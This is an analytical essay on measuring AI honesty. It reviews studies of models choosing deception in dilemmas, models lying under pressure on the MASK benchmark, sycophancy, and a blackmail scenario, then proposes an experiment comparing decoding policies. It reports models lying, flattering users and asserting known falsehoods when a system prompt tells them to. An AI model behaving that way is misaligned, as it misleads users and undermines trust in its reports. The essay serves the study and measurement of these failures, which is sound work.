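Without reasoning, the honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time, and its probability tended to fall as the cost of honesty rose. Reasoning made every family of models more honest overall, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues contrast the effect of reasoning on models with experiments on people, who tend to be more honest when they have to answer quickly.

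The models tended to favour whichever option came last, and reasoning generally weakened this bias, which could explain part of the rise in honesty. Honesty did rise more when the deceptive option was last. But it also rose in nearly all cases when the honest option was last, where weakening the bias should have made honesty less likely, so the weaker bias cannot explain the whole effect.

In dilemmas where reasoning changed the model's answer, asking the model to deliberate was often enough to change it before the model had written anything.

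Models differed in which dilemmas they answered more honestly after reasoning. When at least one model in a pair switched from deception to honesty on a dilemma, both did so 17% of the time on average. At that rate, two models that each switched on 100 dilemmas would have about 29 in common. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the change depends more on each model's peculiarities than on the subject of the dilemma.

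*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrote the fewest reasoning tokens when told to tell the truth and more when told to be untruthful. This may be compatible with the results above, since a model may need more reasoning to act out an assigned lie and still choose honesty more often after longer reasoning. In the token study, the models had to follow an instruction that may conflict with their training, and the researchers measured how much they reasoned. Yuan and colleagues let the models choose whether to be honest and, in most settings, fixed the length of the reasoning themselves.

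### Whether the written reasoning predicts the choice

If a model's arguments lead it to honesty, a reader should be able to predict its recommendation from them. Yuan and colleagues took Gemma 3 27B's reasoning on a set of dilemmas, half ending in an honest choice and half in a deceptive one, and cut each text just before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the choice correctly in about 97% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance.

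The reasoning was more informative than that description suggests. With 100 cases of each kind, Gemini would predict deception for 53 of the deceptive cases and only three of the honest ones, so 95% of its predictions of deception would be right. Its overall accuracy would be 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini leaned heavily towards predicting honesty, which lowered its score on the deceptive cases, but the text clearly carried information about the choice. The cut also removed about a fifth of the average text, including the model's stated reasons for its decision.

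Gemma's reasoning often reads like a balanced list of pros and cons, which helps explain why nearly half of the deceptive choices were not predicted. In a second test, the researchers kept the first 1,000 words, so some texts revealed the decision. Accuracy in predicting deceptive choices was then 70% for Gemma, 73% for Olmo and 81% for Qwen, still well below the 93% to 99% for honest ones.

Being able to predict a choice from the reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning caused it. *MoReBench* (2025) tests causation more directly by replacing a model's reasoning about a moral question with an expert's argument for the opposite action. Its results suggest that the content of the reasoning can materially change the final choice. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a finer method on a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone. For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that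 ended in blackmail and regenerated the remainder of each text 100 times from each sentence, which can show where blackmail becomes likely.

Models sometimes make a choice before they write out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could predict whether a model would use an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they shifted the model's internal states along the direction the probe had found, between 7% and 79% of decisions reversed, depending on the model and test, and the models often justified the new decision in their reasoning instead of resisting it. These decisions were practical rather than moral, but Yuan and colleagues found that models also settled on an answer to the dilemmas long before they finished reasoning.

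### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Yuan and colleagues explain the effect of reasoning partly by how stable the answers are. They call deception "metastable", meaning that it lasts until a small disturbance tips it into a more stable state. On their account, the internal states that lead to deceptive answers form small, scattered regions, while those that lead to honest answers form a larger one. The internal state changes as the model writes, and it leaves a small region more easily than a large one.

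The researchers disturbed the models' answers in three ways. They reworded the dilemmas, sometimes swapping the order of the options. They sampled five reasoning texts at temperature 1 and compared the answers from the last four with the answer from the first. They also added random noise to the model's internal states while it was writing. Under all three, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse. The paper plots the flip rates but doesn't give the numbers. It says that on resampling, a large proportion of deceptive answers became honest, while honest answers flipped at a much lower rate.

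A simpler explanation is that some dilemmas are close calls. Suppose a model answers a given dilemma honestly with probability p each time it reasons about it afresh. Its answer rarely changes if p is near 0 or 1 and often changes if p is near one half. If p is near 1 for most dilemmas and near one half for some, many of the model's deceptive answers will come from the close calls, where answers are most likely to change.

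For resampling, the arithmetic goes further. All five answers come from the same distribution, so an honest answer followed by a deceptive one is exactly as likely as the reverse. Both have probability p(1 − p). The expected number of flips is therefore the same in each direction, but the two rates divide it by different totals. If E is the average over all dilemmas, then

share of honest answers that flip = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

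share of deceptive answers that flip = E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − E[p])

Deceptive answers must flip four times as often as honest ones when 80% of answers are honest, and nine times as often when 90% are. The table shows three invented models, each honest 80% of the time.

| Dilemmas | Honest answers that flip | Deceptive answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| 70% always honest, 20% evenly split, 10% always deceptive | 6% | 25% |
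| 40% always honest, 50% with p = 0.8, 10% always deceptive | 10% | 40% |

In the last row, half of the honest answers and half of the deceptive ones come from dilemmas where the model gives the same answer in every sample. Deceptive answers still change four times as often as honest ones on resampling. The resampling result therefore shows that honesty was more common, but not whether deceptive answers are also unstable for another reason.

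After reasoning, Gemma put more than 90% of the probability on its chosen option. The dilemmas could still be close calls, because this figure measures its confidence after one particular chain of reasoning. A model can reason through the same dilemma five times, be almost certain each time, and still reach different answers.

The other disturbances are weaker evidence than they seem. Rewording works much like resampling if the original wording is one of several equivalent versions. Noise mostly had no effect when the model answered without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think this is because noise builds up over many reasoning steps. But noise also changes what the model writes, so adding it may partly amount to resampling the text.

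They also read off the model's answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and found that runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones. Honest and deceptive runs alternate, so their numbers in any text differ by at most one. Longer honest runs therefore largely mean that more of the answers were honest. This was true even in texts that ended in deception, which suggests a persistent tendency towards honesty.

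The best evidence for scattered regions comes from blending internal states. The researchers took the states at the end of two reasoning texts that led to the same answer, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the answer's probability stayed above one half. It always did for pairs of honest answers, but for pairs of deceptive answers it fell below one half on 16% of the paths for Gemma 3 12B and on half of them for Olmo 3 7B. It never fell below one half for Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 4B, although deceptive pairs were somewhat less stable than honest ones in these models too when the researchers added strong noise. Olmo may also have assigned lower probabilities to its deceptive answers from the start.

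A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive answers that a model gives equally often, say 70% of the time. If noise or rewording still overturned more of the deceptive answers, the theory of stability would explain a difference that the frequencies do not.

The effect of reasoning itself still holds despite this criticism. Answers with and without reasoning come from different policies, so the numbers of changes towards and away from honesty need not be equal. More answers changed towards honesty than away from it.

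### Average scores barely move with temperature

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception on prompts that give no reason for it. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. Some lists had a missing link, so the right answer was no. They then asked a shorter question about the same gap.

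Their "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Their "deceptive intention" score is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones. A model that is right on 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones scores log 2, or 0.69, which indicates a tendency to assume missing links. The researchers also reversed the questions to cancel out any general preference for "yes" or "no".

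With ten names in the chain, the behavior score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0 for o4-mini. In a test of OpenAI models, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on either score.

It is doubtful that these scores measure deception. A model that takes a shortcut on a long list and works carefully through a short question would get the same scores without concealing anything. In one example, Qwen3 235B added an invented link to its reasoning. When its two answers conflicted, it reasoned for less time about the long question than about the short one, as expected if it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic uses a stricter comparison when collecting examples of factual lies. Its researchers first ask the model for its view in a neutral setting, then apply pressure and check whether the answer contradicts that view.

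Temperature also has little effect on sycophancy within the usual range, though selection with a reward model can increase it. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) showed models a user's message with two replies, one well reasoned and one flattering or overly agreeable, and asked for the letter of the better reply. The table shows how often three models agreed with human judges on 75 such pairs.

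| Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 92.0% | 18.7% |

Each pair counts for 1.3 points, so no score changed by more than one pair between temperatures 0.5 and 1. Pandey and colleagues attribute the falls at temperature 2 to incoherent replies that did not give a letter. This explanation is convincing for Gemma, since guessing between A and B would score about 50%. It is less convincing for GPT-4o, which classified all 14 of its own errors at that temperature as forms of sycophancy. The paper's text also puts GPT-4o's score at temperature 2 well below 50%, which contradicts the paper's table.

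### Reconciling stable averages with changing answers

As with factual questions, individual answers can flip often while the average stays stable. The tests also differ in where randomness enters. Wu and colleagues asked for one word, and Pandey and colleagues for one letter, so temperatures up to 1 have little effect if the model strongly prefers one reply. When a model reasons first, any of several hundred sampled tokens could change the course of its argument.

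*Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a small study by haliseker, shows this happening. Two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered 52 moral dilemmas, then answered again after a user expressed the opposite opinion. One changed its answer 31% of the time and the other 12%. The changes were concentrated on dilemmas where the first answers had already varied across prompts, temperatures and random seeds. On the dilemmas where the models rarely changed their answers, they had given the same first answer 99.5% of the time.

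The model's internal states before the second round of reasoning were almost identical whether or not it then gave way to the user, so haliseker concludes that random sampling during the reasoning largely determined the outcome. The reasoning also looked much the same, with similar length and hedging. In 73% of the cases where it gave way, the model built a new ethical argument for the user's position, for example switching from saving the most lives to respecting each person's right to life.

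To test this explanation, researchers would need to run the same dilemmas at several temperatures, with many rounds of reasoning at each, and report the share of honest answers and how often the answer to each dilemma changes. If the explanation is right, the share of honest answers should stay fairly level between temperatures 0.5 and 1, and most of the changes should come from the close calls.

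The decoding policy would still matter even if the average were stable. Majority voting favours whichever answer is more common, so it would make the model more consistently honest on some dilemmas and more consistently deceptive on others.

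## How to test whether a decoding policy preserves honesty

A direct test of a decoding policy would keep the model and the questions fixed, change only the policy, and compare each answer with the model's beliefs. The experiment proposed below combines existing and new parts. The existing parts are a benchmark that compares a model's claims under pressure with its claims in neutral conditions, several ways of ranking a model's candidate answers, and a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance. The new parts are a single record of the model's beliefs, used for every policy, a rule for which questions to count, and a comparison of seven policies on those questions.

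### The MASK benchmark

The closest existing test is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt asks about it neutrally. Another, written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false claim would be useful.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone believe the statement. They wrote their examples so that a false claim could plausibly mislead a user or some other audience, rather than testing for intent.

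To find B, they ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A judge model works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. Evasive replies and cases without a belief don't count as lies. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

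The table shows results for five models, in percentages. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of lies among replies in which the model made a clear claim about something it had a belief on.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies among clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 56 |
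| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 49 |

The smallest of these models lied least often, mainly because it seldom made a clear claim that contradicted a stable belief. This also affects the paper's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. The link between computing power and dishonesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples on which a model had no belief.

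They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. So it did not lie in any of the ten runs on 37% of the prompts, and it lied roughly 71% of the time on the rest. A majority vote returns the more common reply, so it could make GPT-4o lie more often than a single sample does.

### Results on later models

Scores have risen a lot since then. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. The highest score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's published figures, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

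Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a one-person replication, covers seven newer models. Most fit the old pattern of high accuracy and low honesty, but two were clearly more honest than expected from that pattern.

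A few results on the leaderboard also come close to a comparison of decoding policies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without reasoning and 82.1% with it. o3-mini did not improve with more reasoning, scoring 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at low, medium and high effort.

The Claude result is hard to interpret. The score counts evasive replies and missing beliefs as honest, and these make up about 25% to 35% of responses, according to Scale Labs. After reasoning, Claude may have told the truth more often, or it may have avoided the question more often. Scale Labs also tests each leaderboard entry with both kinds of prompt, so reasoning may have changed the recorded beliefs as well as the claims.

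### Eliciting a belief also requires a decoding policy

A researcher who asks a model what it believes has to turn probabilities into text, just as a user does. The recorded belief and the honesty score therefore both depend on a decoding policy.

Suppose a model under pressure always says a rumour is true, but answers "false" 75% of the time when asked neutrally at temperature 1. The three-question check counts a lie only when all three neutral answers are "false", which happens 42% of the time (0.75³). The honesty score is therefore 58%, although most of those cases are counted as the model having no belief. If the researcher uses greedy decoding for the neutral questions instead, all three answers are "false" every time and the score is zero, even though the model's claims under pressure are the same in both tests. Greedy decoding also makes the check useless, because asking an identical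 question three times will nearly always produce the same answer.

Recording the model's belief once and using that record for every policy solves part of the problem, because changing the policy can then affect only the answers. But how the belief is recorded can still favour one policy. If the record is the most common of many answers to a neutral question, a majority vote on that question will match it almost by definition, while a single sample will sometimes differ.

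Wu and colleagues argue that we can't assume a model's answer to a neutral prompt is honest. They measure belief by asking an easier question about the same fact, but getting that answer also requires a decoding policy. A probe avoids sampling, though it may track something other than belief.

### Counting only the questions on which measures agree

No single measure is free of this problem, so the experiment should use several that work in different ways:

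- Repeated answers: the model answers the neutral question 20 times at temperature 1, in several wordings. An answer counts as favoured if it makes up at least 80% of the total.
- Validation: in a new conversation, the model judges whether each candidate answer is correct, and separately whether it is incorrect. Combining the two verdicts cancels a general tendency to say yes.
- Use: the model makes a recommendation or a bet that depends on the fact. Ren and colleagues give the example of directions to the capital of France, which should lead to Paris if the model believes that Paris is the capital.

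On open models, a probe can be a fourth measure. The main analysis would include only questions on which the measures give the same answer.

Suppose two measures each pick the wrong one of two possible answers on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and the agreed answer is wrong on 1.2% of those (0.01 / 0.82). But two measures of the same model are likely to share some errors. If half of each measure's errors coincide, the measures agree on 90% of questions, and the agreed answer is wrong on 5.6% of those (0.05 / 0.90).

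A policy that reranks answers with a validator has an unfair advantage if the validator also helps define the belief. When testing that policy, researchers should select questions and record beliefs using only the other measures, and compare the policy with a single sample on the same questions. Similarly, they should leave out the repeated answers when testing majority voting. The design needs at least three measures because one may have to be left out, and two must still agree for a question to be included.

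The drawback is that the results apply only to questions on which the model has a settled answer. The question about the Volvo bus would be excluded, because Gemma's string probabilities favoured BMW while its probe favoured Volvo Buses. Researchers should report how many questions they excluded, and can still use those questions to test whether a policy abstains when it should.

### Seven policies

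The experiment needs an open-weight model, because users of several leading commercial models can't set the temperature. It also needs three kinds of prompt: plain factual questions, the same questions from a user who suggests a wrong answer, and MASK's pressure prompts. In 274 of the 1,000 public MASK examples, the prompt states the fact and there is no separate test of belief, which leaves 726 for this experiment.

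For each prompt, the model generates 16 responses at temperature 1. Five of the seven policies use this same pool, so differences among those five can't come from different samples.

| Policy | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Takes the most probable token at each step |
| One sample | Returns the first response in the pool |
| Majority vote | Returns a response that makes the most common claim in the pool |
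| Validator reranking | Returns the response that the model itself rates most likely to be correct |
| Best-of-16 | Returns the response that a reward model scores highest |
| Reasoning first | Generates one new sample at temperature 1, with reasoning before the answer |
| Abstaining | Follows the majority vote if at least 12 of 16 responses agree, and otherwise replies "I don't know" |

All the policies should have the same limit on the length of the final answer, and the judge should not know which policy produced a response. The other safeguards in Sun's checklist apply too, especially using several judges. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the original judge in that study on only 67.6% of answers. The judge's verdict also depends on how its output is decoded. When two judges each labeled 17 answers twice at temperature 0, each changed one label.

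### Four scores instead of one

A single honesty score can improve for several reasons, including more evasion, so the experiment should report four results separately:

- Contradiction: the response makes a clear claim that differs from the recorded belief.
- Factual error: the response makes a clear claim that is false.
- Abstention: the response makes no clear claim.
- Stated confidence: how sure the response sounds, or the percentage it gives if asked for one.

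The rate of errors and the rate of answers that contradict the model's beliefs can move in opposite directions. For example, if best-of-n selects a true answer that the model doesn't favour, the answer contradicts the model's belief but isn't an error. A user would probably welcome that answer, but it is less useful as evidence of what the model believes.

Researchers should report contradictions and errors both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions answered. Suppose two policies are tested on the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and contradicts the model's belief on ten, while the second answers 50 and contradicts it on six. The second policy has a lower rate over all questions (6% against 10%) but a higher rate among the questions it answers (12% against 10%).

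The test also needs to split abstentions by whether the model has a settled belief, because "I don't know" is honest only if it has none. Under pressure, refusing to answer can be a way to avoid lying, so the test needs to report results for the three kinds of prompt separately.

Comparing a system's stated confidence with how often its answers are right shows whether that confidence is well calibrated. A second comparison, with the share of samples that support the answer, shows whether it reflects how much the samples disagree. For example, if 10 of 16 samples support a claim and the system states 95% confidence, its stated confidence is 32.5 points higher than the share of samples supporting the claim.

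The Brier score, (c − x)², is a suitable penalty for calibration, where c is the stated confidence and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On questions the system gets right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%, so overstating confidence brings no advantage.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A developer who chooses a decoding policy by accuracy alone has no reason to choose one that abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

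They propose setting a confidence threshold t and stating it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but by its own formula that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

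The next table compares two invented policies on 100 questions. One always answers and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Threshold | Always answers | Abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | −300 | −40 |

The abstaining policy has the best score at every threshold above zero in the table, but at 0.9 it would score higher if it never answered. Reporting results at several thresholds shows which uses a policy suits.

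Abstaining when samples disagree works well for some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A system that compared these answers could have replied "I don't know".

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that every sample repeats. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, it separated GPT-5.4's wrong answers from its right ones no better than chance on four of seven question sets. On the other three, when a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had higher semantic entropy about 62% of the time. Token probabilities can help when all the samples agree, but 21% to 56% of the unanimous hallucinations, depending on the question set, had less token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Researchers should therefore use separate questions with known answers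 to set the cut-off for abstaining.

### How many questions the experiment needs

When two policies answer the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ are evidence of which policy is better. Sun compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.3 on 817 questions, and the results differed on 114 of them (14%). The higher temperature did better on 61 and worse on 53, a net gain of 8 questions, or 1 percentage point.

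If one policy wins on b of n questions and the other on c, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error is 1.3 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.6. If each policy had answered a different set of 817 questions, the interval would have been about ±4.7 points.

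To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, when the policies differ on a share d of questions, the experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. With d = 0.14 and δ = 0.01, this is about 11,000. The second column of the table covers policies that differ more often, as best-of-n and greedy decoding might.

| Difference to detect | Policies differ on 14% of questions | Policies differ on 30% |
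|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,000 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 5,900 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 430 | 930 |

These figures are for a single comparison. Comparing six policies with a single sample and a stricter test to limit false alarms raises the number of questions needed to detect a one-point difference to about 17,000. Errors by the judge raise it further. If a judge got 13.6% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, a true difference of 1 point would appear as 0.73 points, and the policies would seem to differ on about 31% of questions instead of 14%. A single comparison would then need about 46,000 questions instead of 11,000.

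The public part of MASK has too few examples to reliably detect small differences between policies. If the measures of belief agreed on 80% of its 726 usable examples, about 580 would remain. If two policies differed on 14% of those, the experiment could reliably detect only an overall difference of about 4 percentage points or more. The pressure prompts could still reveal large effects, but detecting small ones would require the factual questions, which are much easier to collect.

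Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that a policy preserves honesty, because a small experiment will often miss a real effect. Researchers should decide in advance how large an increase in contradictions they would tolerate, say 2 percentage points, and accept a policy only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below that. If the policy doesn't change the overall rate of contradictions, but results differ on 14% of individual questions, a test with about 2,700 questions gives the policy an 80% chance of passing.

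### What would count for and against each policy

The baseline for the table is one sample at temperature 1, which adds no selection or reasoning.

| Policy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Fewer contradictions than one sample | More contradictions, especially where a favoured answer has several wordings |
| One sample | No more contradictions than greedy decoding | Contradictions on questions where most of the pool states the recorded belief |
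| Majority vote | Fewer contradictions, with stated confidence that reflects the split | More lies under pressure, or the same confidence for 9 votes as for 16 |
| Validator reranking | Fewer contradictions when the validator plays no part in recording beliefs | A gain that disappears under that condition |
| Best-of-16 | No rise in contradictions when the user suggests a wrong answer | Contradictions that increase with the number of samples on those prompts |
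| Reasoning first | Fewer contradictions and no more factual errors | More contradictions and more factual errors under pressure |
| Abstaining | Fewer contradictions and errors among the answers given, with abstentions mostly where the model has no settled belief | Abstentions on settled questions, or no fewer errors among the answers given |

Evaluators should report best-of-16 results separately for prompts that contain a user's mistake and prompts that don't, because averaging the two can hide harm in one group, as Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy.

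Reasoning is the hardest policy to judge because it can change what the model believes. A model that works out the right answer can contradict its earlier belief without being dishonest. Researchers should ask the model the question again after it reasons, in a neutral conversation that includes the facts it recalled but leaves out the pressure and the model's conclusion. If the new belief matches the final answer and the answer is right, the reasoning probably corrected a mistake. If the model returns to its original belief, it probably reasoned its way to a claim it does not believe.
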